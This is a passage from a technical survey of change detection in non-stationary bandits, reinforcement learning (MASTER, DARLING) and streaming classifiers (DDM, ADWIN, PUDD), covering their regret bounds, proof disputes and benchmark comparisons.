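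| Rounds | Regret, round-robin | Regret, learned | Changes detected, round-robin | Changes detected, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 | 13.9 |

In the shortest runs, which had 9.3 changes on average, learned probing cut the mean delay for detected changes from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 but barely affected regret. In the longest runs, which averaged 15.7 changes, it cut the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and reduced regret by about 13%. Gerogiannis and colleagues attribute the larger benefit to longer stationary segments, which give the agent time to probe the same action repeatedly.

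These averages come from only 10 to 15 runs per setting, and the learned rule has no regret guarantee. The tests must also have used more forced exploration than the schedule in DAL's theorem. Under that schedule, the first cycle would last longer than the run at all four horizons, so each action would get a single forced trial. The detectors used only forced trials in these tests, so they would have had one observation per action.

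The lower bound also applies to learned probing. After the change, an action's score can't rise until the agent tries that action, so every block has to begin with a trial of each action.

### When all arms change together

The lower bound relies on a change that affects only an arm the agent rarely plays. If all arms change at once, the agent can detect the change from the arm it plays most. ADR-bandit, by Komiyama and colleagues, therefore uses no forced exploration. It applies an adaptive-window test (see the section on streaming classifiers) to each arm's rewards and restarts everything after any alarm.

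Its guarantee for abrupt changes requires them to be "global". Let ε be the smallest movement in any arm's mean at a change. The stationary periods before and after the change must each last at least

32D · ln(T³) / (2ε²)

rounds, where D is a number such that the learner plays some particular arm at least once in every D rounds. The ratio between the largest and smallest movements must also stay below a fixed constant. Every arm therefore has to move, since a single unchanged arm would make ε zero. For ε = 0.2 and a million rounds, the required period is about 16,600 rounds even if D is 1.

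For gradual change, the assumption is that some constant C between 0 and 1, but not 0 itself, satisfies

|μᵢ,ₜ − μᵢ,ₛ| ≥ C |μⱼ,ₜ − μⱼ,ₛ|

for any two arms i and j and any two times s and t. Whenever one arm's mean has moved, every other arm's mean must have moved by at least a fixed fraction as much.

With a suitable learner, ADR-bandit's regret is of order ln T when nothing changes and of order √(NAT), up to logarithmic factors, when there are N abrupt global changes. This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines's result, because only one arm changes in the problem they use.

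Komiyama and colleagues also tested a case that violates the assumption. It has 100 arms with means from 0.01 to 1.00. For the middle third of the run, the ten best arms drop to 0.5, while the other 90 stay the same. They ran ADR-bandit with Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. This version sometimes missed a change, and its regret grew in proportion to T.

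The agent should notice the drop in the ten arms, because it is probably playing one of them at the time. Their recovery is harder to detect, because by then the agent should have settled on the arm with a mean of 0.90. That arm hasn't changed, so the agent's rewards don't indicate that better arms are available again.

Even so, this version had lower regret than the algorithms with forced exploration. Missing the recovery adds little regret in this test, at most 0.10 per round in the last third of the run. A forced trial of a random arm adds nearly 0.5, so forced exploration would add as much regret as the missed recovery if it took up about 7% of all rounds. Forced exploration could easily have the lower regret if the unnoticed arm were much better than the one the agent was playing.

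ADR-bandit also earned more than the other methods on a week of click data for ten online advertisements, although advertisements need not change together. Besson and colleagues mention another exception, in which rewards can only fall, as they might with machines that wear out. A rejected arm can then become the best only if the current best gets worse, and the agent can observe that decline directly.

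### When a trial is dangerous

Forced exploration requires an agent that can tolerate bad trials. In DAL's regret bound, the regret from exploration is proportional to the largest gap in mean reward. The previous section's example, with two arms and four changes in a million rounds, balanced 40,000 forced trials against 40,000 rounds of detection delay. If a forced trial adds 100 times as much regret as a round of delay, the best balance is 4,000 forced trials and 400,000 rounds of delay.

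That calculation still assumes that later rewards can make up for the harm. An antibiotic that stopped working because of resistance may start working again, but a doctor can't give it to every 1,600th seriously ill patient to test whether it has.

Sometimes the agent can learn about a dangerous option by testing safer ones. In a linear bandit, it can monitor only safe options if their rewards together are enough to estimate the weight of every feature, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose the safe options have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the dangerous one has (0, 1). If the second weight rises by 0.5, the dangerous option's mean reward also rises by 0.5, but the first safe option's mean doesn't change and the second's rises by only 0.05. Detecting a shift one tenth the size takes about 100 times as many observations.

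An agent that refuses dangerous trials may keep avoiding an option long after it has become safe if no safe action provides evidence about that option.

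## Restarts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, an action can affect the agent's later choices because it both earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state, such as another place on a map. The usual model is the Markov decision process, where the mean reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. In the episodic version, the agent takes H actions and then returns to a starting state, for T episodes. (H no longer stands for a hazard rate.) A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and step. Dynamic regret now compares the agent's policy in each episode with the best policy for that episode.

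In reinforcement learning, a change can affect rewards, transitions or both. For a delivery robot, a customer who moves away changes a reward, and a locked door changes a transition. The locked door doesn't change the reward at any location, so a test that compares rewards location by location would miss it, even though the door blocks the robot's best route.

States also make changes harder to detect. A bandit agent can try any arm at any time, but an agent in an environment with states must first reach the state where the change occurred. Suppose a lock has 20 positions, and at each one, one of two actions leads to the next position while the other ends the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the last position about once in 524,000 episodes, so it will almost never detect a change in the reward there.

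Early methods looked for changes in the agent's model of its environment. RL-CD, which Bruno da Silva and colleagues published in 2006, keeps several models of the rewards and transitions and uses whichever currently predicts best. When all of them predict badly, it starts a new one. Keeping the old models helps if earlier conditions return, but RL-CD has no regret guarantee.

Two later methods, MASTER and DARLING, have regret guarantees. After an alarm, both discard everything learned so far. MASTER checks whether the agent's rewards are consistent with what its learning algorithm guarantees in an unchanging environment, while DARLING tests the rewards and transitions directly.

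### MASTER: testing the learner's guarantee

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a wrapper for existing learners. It treats each episode as one round, with the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In every round the learner must supply an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, as UCB does with its highest upper confidence bound. If the environment doesn't change, then with high probability the estimate is never below the true value of the best policy and, over n rounds, exceeds the rewards the agent earns by at most ρ(n) on average, where ρ(n) shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

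Each statement gives a test. MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, and within a block it restarts everything if either of these happens:

- Test 1: a copy of the learner finishes its run with an average reward at least 9ρ̂ above the lowest estimate since the block began. The rewards are too good, so some policy must have improved.
- Test 2: since the block began, the estimates have exceeded the rewards by at least 3ρ̂ on average. The rewards are too poor, so the agent's policies must have become worse.

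The margin ρ̂ is a stricter version of the learner's guarantee,

ρ̂(n) = 6 (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) · ρ(n),

where n is the number of rounds in the average and δ is the tolerated probability of error.

Test 1 needs fresh copies because a learner that has run for a long time rarely tries policies it has rejected. MASTER therefore schedules new copies of many lengths at random. For example, a block of 65,536 rounds has 256 slots for copies that last 256 rounds, and each slot gets one with probability 1/16. About 16 such copies run, taking up about 6% of the block. The shortest copy scheduled for a round makes the decision, and the longer ones pause. Short copies can reveal large improvements quickly, but detecting small improvements takes a longer copy. This is also forced exploration, but the agent tries whole learning runs instead of single actions.

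The method is general enough that Wei and Luo apply it to several kinds of bandit and to episodic decision processes, with a different learner in each case. The agent doesn't need to know the number of changes N or the variation V. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem, the bound on its regret is the smaller of √((N+1)T) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T. The bound covers both gradual and abrupt change, and it doesn't require changes to be far apart or states to be easy to reach. For tasks that never reset to a starting state, the best version also requires a limit on how long the agent needs to travel between states.

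### Thresholds that the rewards cannot reach

The logarithms in the margin turn out to matter a great deal. Test 1 compares two numbers between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 1. Since ρ(n) is at least 1/√n, the threshold for a copy that runs for the whole horizon is at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) / √T,

and it is higher for shorter copies. For 100,000 rounds this comes to about 35, even with δ close to 1, the most favorable value. Test 2's threshold is a third as high, at about 12, which is also out of reach.

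Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate that even with the best conceivable learner, both tests can fire only if the horizon is at least 1.24 billion rounds. By the same formula, Test 2 alone could fire from about 80 million rounds. With the guarantee that Wei and Luo use for ordinary bandits, the minimum for both tests is 143 billion rounds for just two arms. In a later paper, the same researchers give a minimum of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes for decision processes with finitely many states.

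The regret bound has the same problem. With its constants and logarithms written out, it is at least

24 (log₂ T + 1) · ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T).

For 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 267 million, but even an agent that earns nothing loses at most 100,000. The bound exceeds the horizon T, and is therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

To check the calculation, Gerogiannis and colleagues ran MASTER on five-armed bandits for 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting and between about 10 and 3,163 changes. MASTER never declared a change, whereas GLR-klUCB raised 8.3 alarms on average when there were ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size. MASTER's regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted klUCB with 5% probability in each round, regardless of the data. This is as expected, since MASTER without working tests is just a random schedule of fresh learners.

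The thresholds come from the constants in a proof, and a user could lower them, as Besson and colleagues recommend for the GLR test. The experiments show that MASTER as written can't detect changes over any practical horizon, but they don't show whether its tests would work with lower thresholds.

### A disputed step in the proof

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) also object to the step of the proof that limits how long an improvement can go unnoticed. In each slot where a copy of a given length could start, MASTER starts one with probability p. If the agent's estimate has fallen well below the value of the best policy, a copy that finishes before the next change will set off Test 1. The proof therefore counts the slots that pass before the first copy starts. It treats the random choices in different slots as independent, which makes a run of more than (2/p) ln(T/δ)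 slots without a start very unlikely.

Gerogiannis and colleagues object that the proof counts only slots that begin while the block is still running. A block ends early when a test fires, and whether a test fires depends on which copies have run, and therefore on the coin flips. Knowing that the block is still running might therefore change the probability of heads. They argue that removing this condition doesn't help, because MASTER draws a new schedule after an alarm, with its slots in different places. They doubt that the proof can be repaired easily and regard the regret bound as invalid.

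However, the objection may have an answer. A copy that starts in round t can't affect anything earlier, so whether the block is still running in round t depends only on the coins for earlier slots. The coin for round t should then still come up heads with probability p. If this reasoning is enough to justify the whole step, MASTER's bound holds, although it would still guarantee nothing below 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

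### DARLING: testing rewards and transitions directly

DARLING extends DAL, the bandit wrapper by the same group, to decision processes. Its forced trials are whole probing episodes, in which the agent picks every action at random. As in the theory for DAL, the detector and the learner use separate data.

The simplest case is a tabular problem, which has a finite list of S states and A actions, with H steps per episode. Any combination of state, action and step might be the only one to change, so DARLING monitors all S × A × H of them. Each combination has one record for its rewards and one for each possible next state. If there are ten states and an action leads to state 3, the agent adds a 1 to the record for state 3 and a 0 to the other nine. Each next-state record is therefore a sequence of 0s and 1s whose mean is a transition probability, so the agent can monitor it with a test for a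 change in a mean, such as the GLR test. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 100 combinations and 1,100 records. An alarm on any record resets the learner and all the records at the end of the episode.

After k − 1 restarts, the fraction of episodes that the agent uses for probing is

αₖ = √(k · S · A · H) / (2 √T · ln² T),

which rises with each alarm, as in GLR-klUCB and DAL.

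DARLING tests for changes directly, so, like DAL, it restarts even if a change makes no difference to the best policy. If someone locks a door that no good route uses, a robot using DARLING may discard a policy that is still the best one. MASTER's tests depend only on the rewards the agent earns and expects, so such a change is unlikely to trigger them.

An agent can't monitor every state when there are infinitely many. DARLING handles one such case, the linear decision process, where each state–action pair has a known list of d features that determines its mean reward and transition probabilities through unknown weights. As in linear bandits, the agent can monitor just d suitably chosen pairs at each step. It can't keep a record for each possible next state, so it monitors the next state's average features. Some changes in the transitions leave all of these averages the same, so the agent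 can't detect them.

### The least regret that any agent can guarantee

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove what they believe to be the first lower bounds for piecewise-stationary reinforcement learning. In outline, the tabular proof uses a problem in which the agent waits for a number of steps, walks down a tree of states to a leaf, and takes an action there. It then moves to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives no reward. The two states are nearly equally likely whatever the agent does, but one hidden combination of waiting time, leaf and action raises the probability of the good state by ε.

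There are roughly SAH combinations, and the agent needs about 1/ε² trials of each to find the best one. If nothing changes for n episodes, the largest ε at which the agent still can't find the best combination is about √(SAH/n). The agent then loses about εH per episode, or √(SAH³n) over the n episodes. N changes create N + 1 segments of T/(N+1) episodes each, so the total loss is of order √(SAH³(N+1)T). Knowing the change times in advance doesn't help, as with the lower bound for bandits.

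The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms and writing N for N + 1.

| | Tabular | Linear, d features |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(SAH³NT) | d√(H³NT) |
| DARLING with a near-optimal learner | √(SAH³NT) | d√(H³NT) |
| MASTER, if its proof holds | √(SAH⁵NT) | √(d³H⁴NT) |

MASTER's tabular bound is H times the lower bound, where H is the number of steps in an episode. DARLING's bound matches the lower bound, but only under conditions that MASTER's bound doesn't require.

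### States within reach and changes far apart

The first of these conditions is reachability. When the agent acts at random, it must have at least some probability p_m of being in any given state at any given step. This can't hold at the first step, when the agent is always in the starting state, so the condition makes sense only for states that can occur at that step. The agent doesn't need to know p_m, but if p_m is tiny, as in the lock with 20 positions, detection takes an extremely long time.

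An earlier algorithm by Cheng and colleagues (2023) made a stronger assumption, that every action could lead to every state with at least some fixed probability. This is impossible with infinitely many states, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. DARLING's linear version requires only that each of the d monitored pairs come up with a probability of at least 1/(2d) under random play. That is still demanding, because d pairs must then account for at least half of everything the agent encounters at every step.

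The second condition is separation between changes, as in DAL. The gaps have to be especially long here because a probing episode yields an observation of a given combination with a probability of only about p_m/A. With ten equally likely states, two actions, five steps and a horizon of 50,000 episodes, the formula for αₖ gives one probing episode in every 5,236, and a given combination comes up in one in 20 of those. With the threshold from the DARLING experiments, the GLR test needs at least 14 observations even for the clearest possible change, from all zeros to all ones. Collecting them would take about 1.5 million episodes, 30 times the length of the run.

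Reachability also weakens the claim that DARLING matches the lower bound. In the proof, the regret from detection delays contains a factor of A²/p_m², which the order notation omits. If all S states can occur at a step, p_m is at most 1/S, so the factor is at least S²A². A sharper inequality could probably remove the squares, but a factor of 1/p_m would remain. The match is therefore convincing for how regret scales with the number of changes and the horizon, but less so for how it scales with the number of states and actions.

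### Experiments with DARLING

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DARLING with MASTER and several other methods on ten benchmark problems, five tabular and five linear. The tabular ones include a combination lock, mazes with two goals, and a river where the agent has to swim against the current. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes, with an average of about 9, 76 or 659 abrupt changes. DARLING earned the most reward at all three rates of change, in both the tabular and the linear problems. It also did well under gradual drift. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the tabular problems, less than MASTER.

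The paper acknowledges that almost all of these tests violate the separation and reachability conditions, so the results do little to test the theorem. It is also unclear how much of DARLING's lead comes from detection. According to the paper, the experiments set αₖ by the formula in the theorem. On the combination lock, which has ten states, two actions and five steps, that formula gives only ten probing episodes in the first 50,000 (with natural logarithms). No record could then reach the 14 observations the GLR test needs to raise an alarm. On a linear benchmark with ten features, the formula gives four probing episodes. Either the experiments probed more often than the formula implies, or much of DARLING's advantage came from the strong learners inside it, UCB-MQ and LSVI-UCB++.

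The linear experiments also left out a step that the theorem requires. After every restart, the agent is supposed to act at random for

32 · A · d · ln(128 A H d T / p_m)

episodes to find out which pairs it can reach often enough to monitor. For the linear benchmark with ten features, seven actions and ten steps, this comes to about 56,000 episodes, more than the whole run. The researchers simply chose pairs with suitable features and report that the choice made little difference.

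The comparison with MASTER was uneven in one respect. DARLING used the lower GLR threshold that Besson and colleagues recommend and a false-alarm probability of 1/√T per record, although its theorem requires less than 1/T. All the other methods ran with the settings from their original papers, and MASTER's original thresholds are too high for the rewards to reach.

The abrupt changes in the five tabular benchmarks are also relatively easy to detect. Four benchmarks swap the rewards of two goals, and the fifth swaps the action that makes progress with the one that doesn't. In each case, the policy that was best before the change gets less reward afterward, so an agent that has learned it could notice the change from its own rewards. None of the benchmarks includes the harder case from the previous section, in which a rejected option improves while everything the agent normally sees stays the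 same.

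## Drift detectors for streaming classifiers

A streaming classifier assigns each arriving item to a category, such as spam or legitimate email. In the standard test-then-train procedure, it predicts an item's label and then learns from the correct one. It usually gets the correct label whatever it predicts, so it doesn't need the forced exploration that a bandit agent needs. One exception is lending, where the lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The agent records each correct prediction as 0 and each mistake as 1, and a change detector monitors this sequence. After an alarm, the agent resets all or part of the classifier.

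### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

An alarm is harder to interpret here than in a bandit problem, because the inputs and the labels can change separately. The standard terms, used in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), are virtual drift for a change in the input distribution p(x) and real drift for a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input.

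Suppose that 20% of emails contain a link, and that 80% of those are spam, compared with 10% of the rest. The best rule is to classify an email as spam if it has a link, which is wrong for 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 12% of emails. The table shows three ways the stream could change.

| Change | Emails with links | Spam among them | Spam among the rest | Error of the old rule | Error of the best new rule |
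|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Inputs only | 60% | 80% | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Labels only | 20% | 30% | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| Labels only, error constant | 20% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

When only the inputs change, the error rate rises even though the old rule is still the best, so retraining doesn't help. In the last row, most emails with links have become legitimate and the rule should change, but the error rate stays at 12% because the rule now makes fewer mistakes on other emails. A detector that monitors only errors can miss this change. Monitoring only the inputs can't detect either change in the labels.

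Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the value of distinguishing changes in the inputs from changes in the labeling rule. On a simulated stream where only the inputs changed, retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. On a stream where the labeling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

### Monitoring mistakes: DDM, EDDM and HDDM

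The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, works like an industrial control chart. It calculates the error rate p over the n items since the last reset, along with its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It also stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014), in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, describe its two thresholds, which in the standard version work as follows:

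1. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM gives a warning and the agent begins storing new items.
2. If the error rate falls again, the agent cancels the warning.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, DDM declares a drift. The agent discards the old classifier and trains a new one on the items stored since the warning.

Suppose the email filter's error rate rises from 12% to 22% after 10,000 emails. Ignoring noise, the warning comes about 340 emails later and the alarm after about 700. The new classifier therefore starts with about 360 relevant examples that a full restart would delete.

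Like any average over all past data, DDM's estimate of the error rate responds more slowly as data accumulate. If the same rise in the error rate comes after 1,000 emails, DDM needs about 270 more emails to raise the alarm, but after 100,000 emails it needs about 2,100 more.

Manuel Baena-García and colleagues published the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) in 2006 to detect gradual change better than DDM. It monitors the number of items from one mistake to the next. At an error rate of 12% this gap averages 8.3 emails, and at 22% it averages 4.5. EDDM adds twice the standard deviation of the gaps to their average and declares a drift when the result falls below 90% of its highest past value. Pears and colleagues report that it outperformed DDM on some datasets but did not significantly improve the detection of gradual change on others.

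EDDM uses the same 90% limit however many mistakes it has recorded. It starts testing after 30 mistakes, when the average gap between mistakes in the example still has a standard error of about 17%, so a 10% drop is quite likely by chance. In Oda's tests, EDDM raised false alarms in every run. DDM, also at its default settings, raised a false alarm in 80% of the runs on an unchanging stream. Komiyama and colleagues list both among detectors with no proven limit on false alarms.

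HDDM, which Isvani Frías-Blanco and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces the multiples of a standard error with margins based on Hoeffding's inequality. The HDDM-A version compares plain averages of the errors, and the HDDM-W version gives recent errors more weight. The inequality limits the probability of a false alarm in a single comparison but not over a whole run, because the detector makes a new comparison after every item.

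### ADWIN: a window that shortens itself

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and chooses its length from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast the world changes. After each observation, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add the observation to the window.
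2. Consider every split of the window into an older part of length n₁ and a newer part of length n₂.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε for some split, drop the older part.
4. Repeat the test on what remains until no split exceeds the limit.

In the version that Komiyama and colleagues analyze, the limit is

ε = √( ln(1/δ)/(2n₁) ) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n₂) ),

which is the sum of two Hoeffding margins. ADWIN therefore resembles the GLR test, which also compares averages across every split. The practical version saves computation by summarizing the window in blocks and testing only some of the splits. It also uses the Bernstein inequality, which takes the variance into account. At an error rate of 12%, the variance is 0.106, less than half of the 0.25 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

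Bifet and Gavaldà's limit on false alarms applies to one step at a time. If the mean has not changed within the window, ADWIN shortens the window at that step with probability at most δ. Komiyama and colleagues point out that the proof is incomplete because it treats the window's length as fixed, when it depends on the data. Their analysis covers all possible windows at once, and setting δ to 1/T³ keeps the probability of any false alarm in T steps to at most 2/T.

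This stronger guarantee makes detection much slower. When the email filter's error rate rises from 12% to 22% after 10,000 emails, the formula with δ = 0.002 gives an alarm after about 460 more emails, ignoring noise. With δ = 1/T³ and a run of T = 100,000 emails, the alarm comes after about 5,060 more.

SeqDrift2, a detector by Pears and colleagues, compares the newest block of observations with a random sample of everything since the last alarm. The sample keeps some old observations, which helps reveal slow changes.

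| Detector | What it compares | Proven limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | current error rate with its lowest past level | none |
| EDDM | current gap between mistakes with its longest past level | none |
| HDDM | averages of past and recent errors | for each comparison |
| SeqDrift2 | newest block with a sample of older data | for each test |
| ADWIN | both sides of every split | for the whole run, if δ is small enough |
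| CUSUM | accumulated evidence for a higher error rate | on average run length, if the old and new rates are known |

All these limits assume independent observations, and most also assume a constant error rate before the change. A classifier that is still learning violates the second assumption because its error rate is falling. ADWIN's basic test responds to changes in either direction, so it may raise an alarm just because the classifier has improved. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that only increases in error should trigger an alarm.

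### Detectors that need no labels, and one that uses them differently

Labels often arrive late or cost money. For example, a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. The D3 detector avoids labels by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones. If this classifier can reliably tell them apart, the inputs have changed. Other label-free detectors compare the two sets of inputs with a statistical test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. STUDD trains a "student" model to imitate the main classifier and monitors how closely their predictions match on new inputs. For the email filter, such methods could detect the increase in links, but not a change in how often emails with links are spam.

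Oda adds a second comparison. One model classifies data as old or recent using the inputs alone, and another uses the inputs and labels together. If the labels make the two periods easier to distinguish, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. If the labels don't help but the inputs alone distinguish the periods, the change is virtual. When the old and recent inputs barely overlap, the detector reports that the kind of change can't be determined.

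On four kinds of simulated stream with ten runs each, this detector had no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of change correctly every time. Forty runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Detection delays ranged from 500 to 1,650 items, and when labels arrived 1,000 items late, the detector found real drift 1,000 items later. It saves 2,000 labels by not retraining after virtual drift, but that figure does not account for the labels it needs for monitoring.

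Detecting drift that leaves the error rate constant requires a more informative measure than whether each prediction was right or wrong. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose an index equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Their detector, PUDD, sorts the index values of correct predictions into several bins and puts all mistakes into a separate bin. It then uses a chi-square test to check whether the proportions in the bins differ before and after each possible change time. A change in the error rate always changes these proportions, but they can also change while the error rate stays constant.

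For example, in the last row of the email table, spam with links gets an index of 0.2 because the classifier gave it a spam probability of 80%. Its share of all emails falls from 16% to 8%, while the share of mistakes stays at 12%. With about 450 emails before and after the change, the chi-square test would typically give a p-value of 0.001.

Lu and colleagues tested PUDD against seven older detectors, including DDM, EDDM and ADWIN, by resetting the classifier after each alarm and measuring its accuracy. In the extended version of the paper (2024), PUDD ranked first in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier when the classifier kept learning between alarms. That count takes the best of three PUDD thresholds, while each older detector had one setting. With its best single threshold, PUDD ranked first in eight. Some margins were tiny, such as PUDD's 95.24% against HDDM-A's 95.20% on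 one simulated dataset.

PUDD's threshold limits the probability of a false alarm for one possible change time, but the detector uses the lowest p-value across all possible change times. Its overall false alarm rate is therefore higher than that limit, and the experiments didn't measure it.

### How the detectors compare

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) measured late and false alarms directly. They trained classifiers on an initial stretch of data, then checked each later batch for drift without updating the classifiers. The three simulated datasets had ten versions each, with changes either abrupt or spread over 500 to 20,000 items.

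Under abrupt drift, ADWIN detected every change without delay and raised no false alarms with any of the five classifiers it monitored. DDM and EDDM missed the change in all ten versions of every dataset. The performance of detectors that compared input distributions depended heavily on the dataset. On one, several detected every change immediately but raised false alarms on 10% to 40% of unchanged batches, while on another, most missed nearly every change.

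Gradual drift reversed part of this ranking. When the change took 10,000 items or more, the false alarm rate of the error-based detectors rose to as much as 100%, while the rate of the input-based detectors stayed fairly stable. Some of those false alarms may have been early detections. MOA, the software that generated the data, normally centers a gradual change on the chosen position, so unless the researchers corrected for this, some batches counted as unchanged already contained new data.

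Each version of the simulated streams had only two unchanged test batches, so it provided only a brief test for false alarms. The test for a change between weekdays and the weekend in real flight records also had only two unchanged days. ADWIN did best on it, detecting the change immediately but raising a false alarm on one of those days. On electricity prices, ADWIN identified the right week with no false alarms, while EDDM and both versions of HDDM raised an alarm for every unchanged week.

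Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted a change at a random time, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. They tuned each of the 14 detectors on six datasets before testing it on the seventh, which avoids fitting the settings to the test data. The table shows average ranks (1 is best) for a few detectors under abrupt change. In a label swap, one class takes on the label of another. In a feature permutation, the input columns change places.

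| Detector | Label swap | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| HDDM-A | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 13.1 | 1.0 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent across all four types of change. ABCD(X) ranked first when the features changed places and near the bottom when only the labels changed, as expected of a method that never uses labels. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual.

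A detector's rank also depends on the classifier it monitors. Iovine and colleagues compare detectors using a score that divides the average time between false alarms by the average detection delay, then multiplies by the share of changes detected. On one stream with gradual drift, DDM scored 29.6, the best of three detectors, when it monitored naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. It scored 1.1, the worst of the three, when it monitored a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive.

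To reduce this influence, they built a very simple classifier for their benchmark. It divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. They used it in nine configurations to compare ten detectors on 16 datasets, with default settings throughout. Gradual drift was again the hardest to detect, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but were slow.

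These results conflict with the other two benchmarks. ADWIN had no false alarms under abrupt drift in 2022, and Page–Hinkley ranked near the bottom in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests even after tuning. The benchmarks used different classifiers, settings and scores, so a high rank in one of them is weak evidence that a detector will suit another application. The finding that gradual drift is harder to detect is more reliable, because it holds in both 2026 benchmarks. (The next section covers methods that adjust the alarm threshold as data arrive.)

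### When the classifier adapts before the alarm

Some classifiers have built-in drift detectors. An adaptive random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector, and the forest replaces a tree when its detector signals a change. An operator may still want a separate alarm to notify people of changes.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adaptive forest can recover from a change before a drift detector raises an alarm. On simulated financial data with 1,080 changes, a Page–Hinkley test detected 932 when monitoring an ordinary Hoeffding tree but none when monitoring an adaptive forest. EDDM's detections fell from 882 to zero. ADWIN, however, detected 1,063 changes with the forest.

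Page–Hinkley and CUSUM raise an alarm only after enough excess errors accumulate. A larger change normally triggers them sooner, but it also makes the forest adapt faster, so the excess errors may end before they trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 25, CUSUM detected none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and only 4% of those that raised it by 50. ADWIN can detect a short burst of errors because it compares averages instead of accumulating a total.

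Replacing trees accounted for little of the recovery. Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors, while the first replacement removed 0.71%. Using a forest that didn't replace its trees restored most of the alarms, and Page–Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes. But after the largest simulated change, that forest was about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive forest.

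The missed alarm does no harm if its only purpose is to trigger a restart, since the forest has already adapted. It matters if someone needs to know that the data has changed, for example that there is a new pattern of fraud. An operator could use the forest for predictions and monitor a second, non-adaptive classifier for alarms, but would then have to run both.

On a real stream of insect-sensor readings with one gradual change, Page–Hinkley had the opposite problem and raised too many alarms, 86 with the adaptive forest and seven with the single tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to unnecessary tree replacements, after which the new tree makes more mistakes until it has learned enough.

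### Resets that help without detecting anything

Many studies judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it resets. Bifet (2017), in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, rejects this method because resetting a classifier without detecting any changes can also improve its accuracy. This happens because labels in many streams depend on the labels just before them. If electricity prices have been rising for an hour, they will probably still be rising at the next reading. A classifier that keeps discarding older data gives more weight to the latest labels, so it benefits from this pattern even if no change point has occurred.

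*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates the problem. It compares classifiers on 11 data streams, using the algorithms' default settings. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the streams. The two insect streams come from experiments with deliberate changes, abrupt in one and incremental in the other.

| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects, abrupt | Insects, incremental |
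|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous label | 84.8 | 91.4 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Naive Bayes, no resets | 76.3 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Naive Bayes, reset every 60 items | 86.3 | 81.5 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Naive Bayes, reset by ADWIN | 82.3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 58.7 |
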